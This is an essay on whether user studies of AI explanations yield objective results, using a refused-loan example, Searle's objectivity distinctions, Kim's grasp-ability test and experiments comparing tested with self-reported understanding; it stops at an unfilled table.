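# Whether user studies of AI explanations can be objective

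## The claim that understanding can be measured as a fact

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why an AI system produced an output, or how the system works in general. Researchers call this information an explanation. People need explanations mostly because deep neural networks compute their outputs through millions of learned parameters, too many for anyone to follow. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, researchers have developed many methods that generate an explanation after the fact, but they have no agreed way of telling which explanations are good.

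Researchers evaluate AI explanations with user studies, in which people see explanations and then rate them, answer questions about them or use them in a task, or with computed metrics, which are scores that software calculates without participants. Many researchers call the metrics objective and the user studies subjective. Others reply that whether a person has understood an explanation is a fact about that person, and that a question with a known answer can establish it. The dispute matters because explanations are meant for people, and if understanding were a matter of opinion, the field could never establish that it had achieved its main purpose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explanation has value only if its recipients can understand it and act on it.

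### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. An applicant has a modest income and €9,000 of debt, and has been in their current job for eight months. The model rejects the application, and the bank sends the applicant an explanation.

The explanation could take either of two common forms. A feature-importance explanation gives each input (or "feature") a number for how much it raised or lowered the output, such as −40 for existing debt, −15 for time in job and +20 for income. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €6,000 instead of €9,000. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change to the inputs that yields a different, typically more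 favourable, output.

Now suppose the bank shows the feature-importance version to a hundred people and asks each of them two questions:

- Was this explanation clear?
- According to the explanation, which feature counted most against the applicant?

The question about clarity has no right answer, because two participants can disagree and both be reporting their impressions accurately. The correct answer to the question about the feature is existing debt, and a participant who answers "income" has misread the explanation, however clear it seemed. The researcher can write the answer key before the study begins, and anyone who marks the forms with it will arrive at the same scores.

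The counterfactual version allows similar questions, including some that take a little inference, such as whether the model would have approved the loan with debts of €8,000. If the explanation's figure of €6,000 reflects the smallest sufficient reduction in debt, the answer is no. A participant who says yes has probably taken €6,000 as just one example of a debt low enough for approval.

Participants' ratings of how clear an explanation is, or how well they understood it, measure self-reported understanding, while scored answers measure tested understanding. Papers often call these subjective and objective understanding. A comprehension test consists of factual questions about the explanation, with an answer key that the researcher fixes in advance. In a prediction task, participants predict what the model will do with the next applicant, and the researcher runs the model to get the answer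 key. Their answers are therefore checked against the AI system rather than the explanation. If the explanation misdescribes the system, the same person can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

### People, tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the most widely used classification of evaluations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers judged explanations largely by a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

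In application-grounded evaluation, real users do real tasks. For a diagnostic model, doctors make diagnoses using the model's explanations, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or discover new facts. In the loan case, the participants would be loan officers working through applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

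Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. Lay people replace the experts, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. For example, members of the public might read an invented refusal and answer questions about it.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. Software scores the explanation on some formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or property in question. They also allowed it for methods not yet mature and where experiments on people would be unethical.

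These levels sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is, not by whether they measure opinion or fact. The examples that Doshi-Velez and Kim give for the middle level, human-grounded evaluation, include both kinds. In one, participants see two explanations and choose the better, which is a preference. In another, which they call forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and must work out the model's output, so the researcher can check their answer against what the model actually gives. In a third, counterfactual simulation, participants must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and the researcher can check their answer by making the change and running the model again.

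The division is still used, both by Stefanowski and in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), which proposes a template where the inventors of a new metric would state its level. This is partly meant to stop people from drawing conclusions about humans from purely technical scores. The risk is real because Gipiškis and Kurasova found, across eleven surveys of the field, that evaluation leans heavily towards tests without people.

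### How "with people" came to mean "subjective"

Some later reviews added a second distinction to the first. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, considered about 350 articles and divided the ways of evaluating explanations into two groups. "Objective evaluations" use formal metrics and automated approaches. "Human-centred evaluations" involve users and draw on their feedback or informed judgement. Vilone and Longo placed the application-grounded level in the human-centred group "because they involve humans". By that reasoning, a study of whether loan officers make fewer mistakes would be classed as human-centred rather than objective, as would a questionnaire on whether they liked the layout.

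The labels fit poorly even within that review. Its human-centred group includes an experiment in which participants saw a regression model with either two or eight features and had to estimate its output, a task with a numerical right answer. Its objective group includes a study at a real company that tracked sales performance indicators to see whether explanations improved the staff's forecasts. That study also involved people, and the review seems to label it objective because the researchers counted results instead of asking for impressions. By that standard, the regression experiment should have been labelled objective too.

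*A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) says that evaluations are commonly classified as subjective or objective according to whether humans are involved. (Knowledge tracing means predicting how a student will do on future exercises from their past answers.) The survey lists both qualitative studies with open-ended questions and quantitative studies with closed-ended questions as subjective, and gives bias and individual differences among evaluators as the weakness of the whole group. Closed-ended questions can be rating scales or exam items, but the classification does not distinguish between them.

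Bai and colleagues recommend objective metrics such as stability and fidelity for developers. For teachers and learners, they recommend interviews, questionnaires and scales to establish whether the explanations are valid and whether users are satisfied and trust the system. They also suggest small social experiments, but in their example participants again review the explanations and judge how interpretable the model is. They don't recommend testing whether a teacher who has read an explanation can correctly say why the model expects a student to fail the next exercise.

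Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) use the same classification in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles on user studies. They report that recent work widely recognises a division between "objective" and "human-centered" evaluation. A paragraph later, they list objective measures among the tools of human-centred studies, with accuracy and completion time as common indicators. The two statements seem inconsistent unless "objective" changes meaning between them.

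In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in their field, which tries to explain systems that learn by trial and reward, routinely leave people out of their evaluations and, when they include them, routinely rely on self-reports. They argue that self-reports of confidence or understanding reveal only users' opinions. Someone who reads mostly studies of this kind could easily conclude that participants can supply nothing else. Gyevnar and Towers instead call for measures of what participants observably do, such as how well they debug a system with an explanation's help.

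Other work had for years treated whether a measure is objective as separate from whether a study has human participants. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments in which people make decisions with AI assistance, classifies measures as subjective or objective, though all the studies it covers have human participants. Its measures of understanding include comprehension quizzes and forward simulation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) advises researchers to collect both objective measures of behaviour and subjective ratings in the same user study, because ratings do not necessarily show how well people perform.

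The clearest statement comes from a seminar held in spring 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In the seminar's report, Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, give each criterion for judging explanations two separate entries, one for the source of the data and one for its type. Three of the criteria are enough to show the effect:

| Criterion | Source | Type | In the loan example |
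|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Human | Subjective | A participant's rating of the statement "I understand how the model decides" |
| Actual understanding | Human | Objective | Whether the participant names existing debt as the feature that counted most against the applicant |
| Fidelity | Model | Objective | Whether existing debt really did count most in the model's calculation |

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the AI system does. Classifying measures by source separately from type makes clear that a measure taken from people need not be subjective. Stumpf and colleagues also want to measure both how well people understand a system and how well they think they understand it, because comparing the two can identify people who overrate their understanding and may rely on the system too much.

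Researchers can test a person's understanding and ask them to rate it in the same sitting. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) did this in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, a study of explanations for group recommendations. They scored each participant's answers to six questions and called the accuracy rate "objective understanding". They also had participants rate two statements, including "I can predict how the model will behave", and called the average rating "subjective understanding". Participants rated the statements before and after the six questions, and the analysis used the later ratings.

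### The argument in premises

No single author sets out the whole case, but its parts are all in use. Put together, they run as follows:

1. An explanation has a definite content. Some statements agree with it and others contradict it.
2. Whether a person has grasped that content is a fact about the person. It does not depend on what the person, or anyone else, thinks of the explanation.
3. Questions and tasks with known answers provide evidence of that fact.
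4. A result is objective, in the sense at issue, if its truth does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.
5. Therefore a user study can give an objective result about understanding, even though people take part in it.

Every comprehension quiz depends on premise 1, because without it nobody could write the answer key. The premise is easy to accept for a list of three numbers but harder to accept for a loosely worded paragraph, which two careful readers might interpret differently. Premise 2 is the distinction Stumpf and colleagues draw between perceived and actual understanding. In the loan example, a participant can feel sure they understood and still name the wrong feature.

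The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment on how the correctness of explanations affects the people who read them, adopts what it calls an abilities-based account of understanding, in which showing an ability such as prediction counts as evidence of understanding, though no single ability captures it in full. "Evidence" is the right word because a participant who guesses among the three features in the loan explanation will be right a third of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence and a run of them is much stronger.

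Premise 4 defines "objective" for this argument. The word can also mean repeatable, or free of the researcher's choices, but the argument as it stands covers neither of those senses. Its conclusion is only that human participation does not by itself make a result subjective, which leaves open how good any particular test is.

Critics have four replies. First, the researcher hand-picks the participants, so their scores may not represent the target population, the people the explanation is meant for. Second, the answers may still be opinions, as Gyevnar and Towers say of self-reports, and scoring an opinion does not make it a fact. Third, the researcher also chooses the questions, and *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) concedes that its user studies could cover only a few representative ones, because nobody can list everything a real user would ask. Fourth, a person can perfectly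 understand a false explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI* that an explanation people find plausible may not be faithful to the model. All hundred participants could give the correct answer, "existing debt", even if the model had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode.

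## What "objective" and "understanding" mean here

Whether these four replies succeed depends largely on what "objective" and "understanding" mean in the argument's conclusion, and researchers use both words loosely. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), for example, people rated conversations they had just had, on points such as how similar the speakers' styles were. Outsiders then answered the same questions about some of the conversations. The study calls the speakers' ratings "subjective" and the outsiders' "objective". The outsiders may well have been more impartial, but their ratings were also opinions.

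Calling a user study objective could mean that its result is independent of anyone's opinion, that it is repeatable, or that it is free of the researcher's choices. A result can have one of these properties without another. For example, a film's average rating on a large website may barely change from week to week, which makes it repeatable, but it is still an average of opinions.

### Independent of opinion

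In *Searle on Realism vs Relativism*, the philosopher John Searle (2022) separates two distinctions that people confuse when they use the words "objective" and "subjective". The first is about knowledge. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective because the facts settle whether it is true, while "Rembrandt was the greatest painter that ever lived" is epistemically subjective because it is a matter of opinion. The second is about existence. Mountains are ontologically objective because they exist whether or not anyone experiences them, while pains are ontologically subjective because they exist only if someone feels them.

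A statement can therefore be about something ontologically subjective and still be epistemically objective. If a patient has toothache, "this patient is in pain" is true even if the dentist thinks the patient is pretending. *Objectivity applied to embodied subjects in health care and social security medicine* quotes Searle's definition of an objective statement as one that people can know to be true or false "independently of the feelings, attitudes, and prejudices of people". It also quotes his conclusion that an objective science of consciousness is possible, even though consciousness exists only subjectively.

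The same reasoning covers understanding. "Participant 12 has grasped that existing debt counted most against the applicant" is a statement about the participant's mind, but nobody's opinion of the explanation makes it true. Understanding suits the argument better than pain in one respect, because people can feel that they understand when they don't, whereas anyone who feels pain is in pain. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Rozenblit and Keil, who had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they systematically overrated their own understanding.

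By Searle's definition, even an opinion survey yields some objective statements. "Seventy of the hundred participants called the explanation clear" is a fact about the participants' opinions. The researcher can't conclude from that fact alone that the explanation is clear, or that seventy people understood it.

Critics are right that marking an answer as correct doesn't make it factual. Suppose a questionnaire asked whether debt was a fair reason to refuse the loan, and the researcher marked "yes" as correct. The score would only measure how far participants agreed with the researcher. So the argument holds in this sense of "objective", but only for questions whose answers the explanation or the model settles.

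Tests of what people can do may miss what understanding is like for them, but this is a less serious problem for user studies of AI explanations than it would be for research on consciousness. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* argues that scientists who study only functions, such as attention and working memory, leave out experience itself because they wrongly assume that science can account only for objective properties. In a user study, what people can do matters more. A rejected applicant needs to know what the bank's model did and what to change, and would be worse off feeling that they understood the decision without knowing those things than feeling confused.

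### Repeatable

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced a standard form for describing evaluations with people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers use it to record, among other details, whether each assessment is objective or subjective. Objective assessments include automatic counts, such as of mouse clicks, and repeating them on the same output will "always yield the same score/result". Subjective assessments involve ratings, opinions and preferences. The form is only for evaluations with people, so its designers evidently thought such evaluations could be objective.

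Taken literally, though, "always" rules out almost any measurement of people. Suppose 80% of all loan applicants would correctly name debt as the main factor, and many researchers each test a random hundred of them. The standard error of each study's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Even if no researcher made a mistake, the scores would differ, with about 95% of them falling between 72% and 88%.

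*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), the new version of the form, softens the definition to say that repeated assessments "should yield" the same result. It also tells researchers to select "subjective" in all cases that are not objective, whereas the original described each option separately. Belz and Thomson say they reworded most of the questions to make them clearer and more consistent. They don't single out this one, so the softer verb may not reflect a change of mind. The old wording is still in use. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark for Quebec French, includes a completed datasheet that has "always", with the box for "objective" ticked.

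"Should" allows for an unspecified amount of error. A better standard for user studies is that repeating the measurement gives the same result within a stated error. To meet this standard, the argument needs a sixth premise, that the test is reliable. A badly worded question might produce 80% one month and 55% the next from the same kind of people.

Researchers can establish reliability only by measuring more than once, and what they learn depends on what they repeat. Marking the same hundred forms again with the same key will give identical scores, which satisfies even the strict definition but shows only that the marking is repeatable. Testing the same people again is awkward because they have seen the questions and may reread the explanation with them in mind. The most informative check is to run the study again with new people from the same population.

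Even a highly repeatable result may not measure understanding. If an ambiguous sentence misleads most readers in the same way, they'll give the same wrong answer every time. A researcher who made the same mistake in the answer key would count them as having understood.

### Free of the researcher's choices

If "objective" means that no choice by the researcher affects the result, then no user study is objective. The researcher picks the participants, the questions and the pass mark, and changing any of them could change the result.

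But the standard is very hard to meet, and even computed metrics don't meet it. A developer who scores explanations by how few features they mention has chosen to measure that property rather than others. Critics who reject user studies for not meeting the standard would have to reject computed metrics too.

The researcher in the loan example decides to ask which feature counted most, but doesn't decide how many people answer correctly. "Eighty of these hundred people named the correct feature" is true whatever the researcher hoped for. That statement includes the researcher's choices, so anyone can see them and object to them. The researcher can't leave them out and simply say that the explanation is understandable.

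Researchers can still influence a result by trying several sets of questions and reporting the one that gave the best score. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet as part of preregistration, which means recording the design before the experiment. This makes it harder to pick the questions after seeing the answers, but it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing easy questions beforehand.

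### Knowing a fact and grasping a connection

It is hard to say how much a person must be able to do before "understanding" applies. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) quotes an example from the philosophy of science. A climate scientist tells her young son that the world has warmed because of rising greenhouse gas concentrations. She is right and he has good reason to believe her, so he arguably knows why the world has warmed. But if someone asks him why, he can only repeat what she said, because he has no idea how a gas could warm anything.

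Some philosophers conclude that knowledge and understanding differ. On their view, people can quite easily acquire knowledge one isolated fact at a time, but understanding requires connecting the facts into a structured whole. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, describe this debate but set it aside because they consider the differences marginal at best.

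The difference matters to someone writing a test. In the loan example, a participant can find the feature that counted most against the applicant by looking for the largest negative number, without knowing what the numbers represent, but can't look up the answer to the question about debts of €8,000. The climate scientist's son could get full marks on a test made up only of lookup questions.

Speith and colleagues report that philosophers usually explain "grasping" a connection by what a person can do. Hills, for instance, lists following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. Grimm proposes the ability to answer questions about how things might have gone differently, and de Regt proposes the ability to make predictions. This helps the argument, because a researcher can observe people doing all of these things.

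### The grasp-ability test

Kim turns this idea into a definition of a good explanation, starting from a disagreement about whether the audience matters. In non-pragmatic theories, an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question, whoever hears it. On this view, a research paper on chromosome 21 explains a child's Down's syndrome even if the listener is the child's brother in kindergarten. In pragmatic theories, a good explanation is a good answer for a particular audience. A picture of humans descending from apes is not strictly correct, since humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but it may teach a kindergartner more about evolution than the correct account would.

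Kim thinks the pragmatic view suits AI better, because there is little point in explaining a system to users who can't understand the explanation. But a well-known problem with this view is that if the goal is just to make oncologists trust an AI's diagnoses, a deceptive explanation might work very well. Kim therefore looks for an account that depends on the audience without being subjective.

The result is the grasp-ability test. An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can understand a statement of the form "x because y", such as "the model refused the loan because of existing debt". The audience understands the statement to the extent that it meets three conditions:

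- The counterfactual condition: the audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
- The moderate factive condition: the statements or pictures that make up "x because y" are reasonably accurate about how the AI works.
- The no-luck condition: the audience's ability to answer is not a matter of luck.

In one of Kim's invented cases, which is close to the loan example, a Black applicant suspects discrimination after a bank's AI rejects their mortgage application. The bank submits ten fake applications, all as well qualified as the real one, and the AI accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from Black applicants. The bank then finds that the AI has learned to link African American names with poor zip codes, and poverty with repayment, and tells the applicant. To check whether the applicant has understood, Kim would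 ask them what would have happened if their name had sounded more like a white person's. The correct answer is that approval would have been more likely.

A guess between two options is right half the time, so Kim would ask several questions or variations of the same one. A person guessing on five such questions would get them all right about 3% of the time. More questions make luck less likely but never rule it out, so a real test can only approximate the no-luck condition.

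A user study can check whether people answer counterfactual questions correctly, and too consistently for it to be luck. Checking whether the explanation is accurate is beyond a user study, because someone has to compare the explanation with the model. Kim applies this distinction to a person who perfectly understands a false explanation. That person has done everything a reader can do, but the explanation doesn't meet the factive condition.

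The test still depends on someone deciding which questions are relevant and how accurate is "reasonably accurate". Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each domain, and compares this to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, a useful human convention. That seems a fair defence of minimum scores, as long as people treat them as conventions too.

Some details are less convincing. In another of Kim's cases, an image classifier identifies a bird as a cardinal because it lacks the black wings of a scarlet tanager. Kim asks what would follow if the bird did have black wings and accepts only "less likely to be a cardinal", although another option, "more likely to be a Scarlet Tanager", seems just as correct. Kim also wants the audience to choose the right answer "confidently", which is not one of the three conditions. Asking people how confident they are would bring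 self-reports back into the test. Kim reports no experiment, so the paper shows how one might define understanding without appealing to opinion, but not how well the definition works in practice.

### Knowing how, and other abilities

Kim's test centres on one ability, which is answering what-if questions. Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding more broadly into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". Each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles", counting down one bottle at a time:

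| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing that the program prints the song and repeats certain lines while bottles remain | Seeing how the countdown eventually stops the repetition, and noticing that the program will wrongly print "1 bottles" |
| Enabledness | Changing the program to start at 77 | Rewriting it to fix the "1 bottles" error |

Buschmeier and colleagues think that comprehension and enabledness depend on each other, and that complex actions regularly require some comprehension. Still, a person can have much more of one than the other. A loan applicant might follow the advice to reduce their debts to €6,000 without knowing why it would work. Another might understand exactly why the model refused the loan but not know what to do about it. A high score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can act on an explanation, and acting on it successfully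 is weak evidence that they comprehend it.

Speith and colleagues go further and treat understanding, in research on explanations, as a set of abilities. They sort these into six clusters, which they illustrate with an AI system that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager. Recognising is knowing what an output refers to, such as that an applicant called April is in tenth place. Assessing is judging when an output is inadequate or unreasonable. Predicting is anticipating what the system will do. Intervening is changing the input or the system to get a desired result, as April might by adding information she knows will influence the ranking. Explaining is giving the causes of an output or describing how the system's parts produce it. Designing, the most demanding, is specifying a whole system that meets given requirements.

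Researchers have already tested most of these in experiments. Speith and colleagues cite studies in which participants worked out a decision tree's output, chose between classifiers of similar accuracy, or identified which values to change to alter a classification. They know of no experiment that tests designing.

Speith and colleagues also consider whether abilities are the same as understanding. A person might understand a system but fail a test because they lack the words to explain it. Another might pass without understanding by repeating an explanation by rote or guessing correctly. They reply that repeating an explanation doesn't count as explaining, and guessing doesn't count as predicting. A careful researcher can detect both by having participants rephrase the explanation or make predictions for a range of cases. They would exclude self-reports, because these can't distinguish a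 sense of understanding from the ability.

They grant that, on a more demanding philosophical account, abilities are only fallible signs of understanding. This is compatible with the argument, because its third premise treats correct answers only as evidence. But a low score could then reflect poor reading or unfamiliar vocabulary as well as poor understanding, so researchers should be careful about what they infer from low scores.

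### The explanation, the output and the model

A test also has to measure the right thing. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish between evaluating the information in an explanation, the understanding it produces, and the further goals that understanding should serve, such as fairness or trust. Even rating scales can mix these up. "This explanation has sufficient detail" is a judgement about the information, while "I now understand how the software works" is a judgement about oneself.

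The goals should be treated separately from understanding because people can reach them without it. An explanation may increase trust merely by making an output look justified, so increased trust is not evidence of understanding.

Speith and Langer combine their scheme with Vilone and Longo's division into objective and human-centred methods. Oddly, the size of a model then counts as an objective measure of understanding, on the theory that smaller models are easier to follow, while participants' answers to factual questions count as human-centred. Yet Speith and Langer themselves point out that size is an unreliable guide, since some large models are easier to understand than small ones. They also acknowledge that psychologists might call the factual questions objective, and say they don't mean to deny that human-centred methods strive for objectivity, so their disagreement with the argument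 is about terminology.

Understanding itself can have different objects. In the hiring example of Speith and colleagues, a rejected applicant wants to understand a single output, the manager may need to understand how the system uses information about applicants, and a developer needs to understand the code. Besides the output and the model, there is also the explanation, which a person can understand without understanding either. Each object calls for its own questions:

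| What the person understands | Question in the loan example | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | According to the explanation, which feature counted most against the applicant? | The content of the explanation |
| The output | Would the model have approved this applicant with debts of €6,000? | Running the model on the changed application |
| The model | Would the model approve a different applicant, with a higher income and debts of €12,000? | Running the model on the other application |

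The five premises support a conclusion only about understanding the explanation. A conclusion about understanding the model's output also requires the premise that the explanation is faithful to what the model did. If the explanation is unfaithful, as in the postcode case, a participant can understand it and still misunderstand the decision.

Concluding that participants understand the model requires a further premise, because an accurate explanation of one decision may not apply to the next. The €6,000 limit was calculated for one applicant, and someone with a different income might face a different limit. Researchers can avoid relying on these premises by asking questions whose answers can be checked against the model's output, as prediction tasks do.

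### Understanding relative to an audience

The same explanation can be clear to a statistician and baffling to a teenager, so it may seem that there's no fact about whether it is understandable. Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *Perlocution vs Illocution*, develop a similar objection using speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. A perlocutionary act is the effect that speech has on a listener, such as comforting them, while an illocutionary act is what the speaker intends, such as making a promise. Sovrano and Vitali argue that if something counts as an explanation only when it has an effect on the listener, its evaluation is "inseparable from the user's opinion or subjective outcome". They argue that evaluation can be more objective under theories that focus on the intention to produce understanding by answering people's questions.

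The weak point is the step from effect to opinion. Whether a ladder is long enough depends on the roof, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, "this explanation is understandable" is incomplete without an audience. A complete version would be "Most adults with no training in statistics can answer these five questions from it," which is either true or false. Searle treats the sentence "I am hungry" similarly. It is true if and only if the speaker is hungry at the time, which is an ordinary fact once we know the speaker and the time. More generally, he argues that although every statement comes from some point of view, it doesn't follow that its truth is relative to that point of view.

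An explanation's effects are easy to confuse with people's opinions of it. Sovrano and Vitali, for example, list effectiveness, efficiency and performance alongside satisfaction and trust as measures that require subjective feedback from people. But a study can measure whether a loan officer finds more errors with an explanation than without it, and need not ask for the officer's opinion.

They make a stronger point when they say that a definition based on effects makes it hard to assess an explanation before anyone has received it. Neither a developer nor a judge can tell from the text alone how well a particular audience will understand it. They argue that, in law, an explanation must give the necessary information in commonly understood language but need not suit each individual. Teaching is different, because an account of relativity that works for a physics student explains nothing to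 a three-year-old. A legal test that doesn't depend on each reader's reaction may be more practical, but that doesn't make the reaction a matter of opinion.

Buschmeier and colleagues raise a related doubt. They write that knowledge is partly subjective because it depends on people's goals and prior knowledge, so two people who read the same book will not know the same things afterwards. That is surely right, but a test can detect such differences. Their other example is more troubling for the argument. People once shared the "knowledge" that the earth was at the centre of the universe, and an examiner of the time would have marked that answer correct. An answer key based on what everyone believes can also be wrong, which is a reason to check it against the explanation or the model instead.

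Naming an audience answers the objection only if the researcher chooses it independently of the results. Any explanation is understandable to "people who are able to understand it", so a researcher who picks the audience after seeing the scores can make the claim trivially true. "People who apply to this bank for loans" defines an audience independently of the results. Its members will differ in how much they understand, so the researcher needs to estimate a proportion, such as the share who can correctly say what would have changed the decision. Whether a hundred participants are enough to estimate that share depends on how the researcher recruited them.

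## Surveys that ask people for their opinion

The quickest way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask what they think. Researchers usually have participants rate their agreement with statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (a Likert scale), then average the ratings.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, designed a scale of this kind to measure satisfaction with an explanation. Participants first work with the AI system and then rate eight statements from 1 to 5. If the bank in the loan example used the scale, the statements would include:

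- From the explanation, I understand how the loan model works.
- This explanation of how the loan model works has sufficient detail.
- This explanation shows me how accurate the loan model is.

The other five are about whether the explanation is satisfying, complete and useful, tells participants how to use the model, and lets them judge when to trust it.

Researchers measure self-reported understanding in much the same way, often with fewer statements. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used only one, "I understand the admission algorithm". Hoffman and colleagues reprint five from an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". Satisfaction and self-reported understanding overlap a good deal, and Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand"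 the system.

### What a rating is evidence of

A rating is good evidence of a participant's opinion, which is sometimes all a researcher needs. For example, a bank choosing between two versions of its explanation may only want to know which one applicants like better. The bank would be mistaken only if it treated the ratings as evidence of what applicants understood.

A participant might strongly agree that an explanation shows how accurate a loan model is. If the researcher then asks how often the model is right and the participant has no idea, the rating was sincere, but the explanation hadn't told the participant what they thought it had.

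Hoffman and colleagues checked their scale in three ways. They asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and dropped one that many found confusing. They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to the statements are strongly correlated, and got 0.86. Finally, they had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones got higher ratings, but with so few volunteers the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

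These checks support the scale as a measure of satisfaction, but none of them compares satisfaction with understanding. Alpha would also be high if gullible readers agreed with every statement and sceptical readers with none. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. Readers have some chance of noticing those faults, but it is harder to notice that an explanation which reads well contains no information.

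Hoffman and colleagues recommend using the scale alongside tests of how well people understand an AI system, such as asking them to predict its output. They warn that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers at the University of Tulsa have run two experiments on the harder case. They call an explanation "placebic" if it sounds like an explanation but gives no new information, and "actionable" if it gives information the reader can use. The idea of placebic information comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who showed in 1978 that people accept fairly uninformative excuses when the inconvenience is small.

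Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested AI explanations using chess puzzles. Online workers practised on simple puzzles, and an AI assistant recommended the right move whenever they got one wrong. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). All three groups then solved new puzzles without help, and scored more for using fewer moves and less time.

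The final test data covered 70 people. The actionable group averaged 0.129, the group with no explanations 0.110 and the placebic group 0.102. The actionable group's average was about 26% higher than the placebic group's, a statistically significant difference, but it was not significantly higher than that of the group with no explanations. Afterwards, 96 people rated their satisfaction with the practice section, and those who had received explanations also rated the assistant's explanatory power. No rating differed significantly between the groups.

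The test result is somewhat fragile. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. They wanted to keep only genuine attempts, but some of the discarded ones may have come from people who had tried hard and learned little.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, then repeated the comparison on a different task with 189 people, 63 in each group. Participants chose the best age, up to 70, for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Waiting brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. After each practice case, everyone saw the correct age. The placebic explanations added remarks such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable ones gave a reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get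 larger payments.

On the test, the actionable group's answers were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant. The actionable group earned more bonus pay for accuracy than either of the other groups. The placebic group did no better than the group with no explanations.

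Again, no rating differed significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the empty explanations just as satisfying as the useful ones. Their statistics support this for only one of the three ratings, satisfaction with the AI assistant, on which a statistical test showed the groups to be about equal. The actionable group rated explanatory power 0.3 standard deviations higher, a difference that a study of this size would more often miss than detect. The same groups' test scores differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. If those figures are about right, telling the useful explanations from the empty ones would take about four times as many participants with the explanatory-power ratings as with the test scores.

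People who made smaller errors on the test were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of 0.39) and thought the explanations more powerful (0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every answer. People who had seen that they did well had an obvious reason to agree with statements such as "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", whether or not the explanations had helped.

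### Other studies with both measures

Cheng and colleagues had found a gap between tested and self-reported understanding several years earlier. Their 199 participants tried to understand an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. The rest used one of four interfaces, each either "black-box" or "white-box" and either static or interactive. The black-box interfaces showed an applicant's attributes and the decision, and the white-box ones also included a bar chart of how the attributes added up to that decision. In the static versions participants browsed a fixed set of applicants, while in the interactive versions they could change the attributes and watch the decision change.

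Everyone answered twelve questions with known answers and rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Some of the questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense about what gets people into university. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers and a self-rating of 4.7. The table shows how much higher the other groups came out:

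| Interface | Extra correct answers (out of 12) | Extra points of self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
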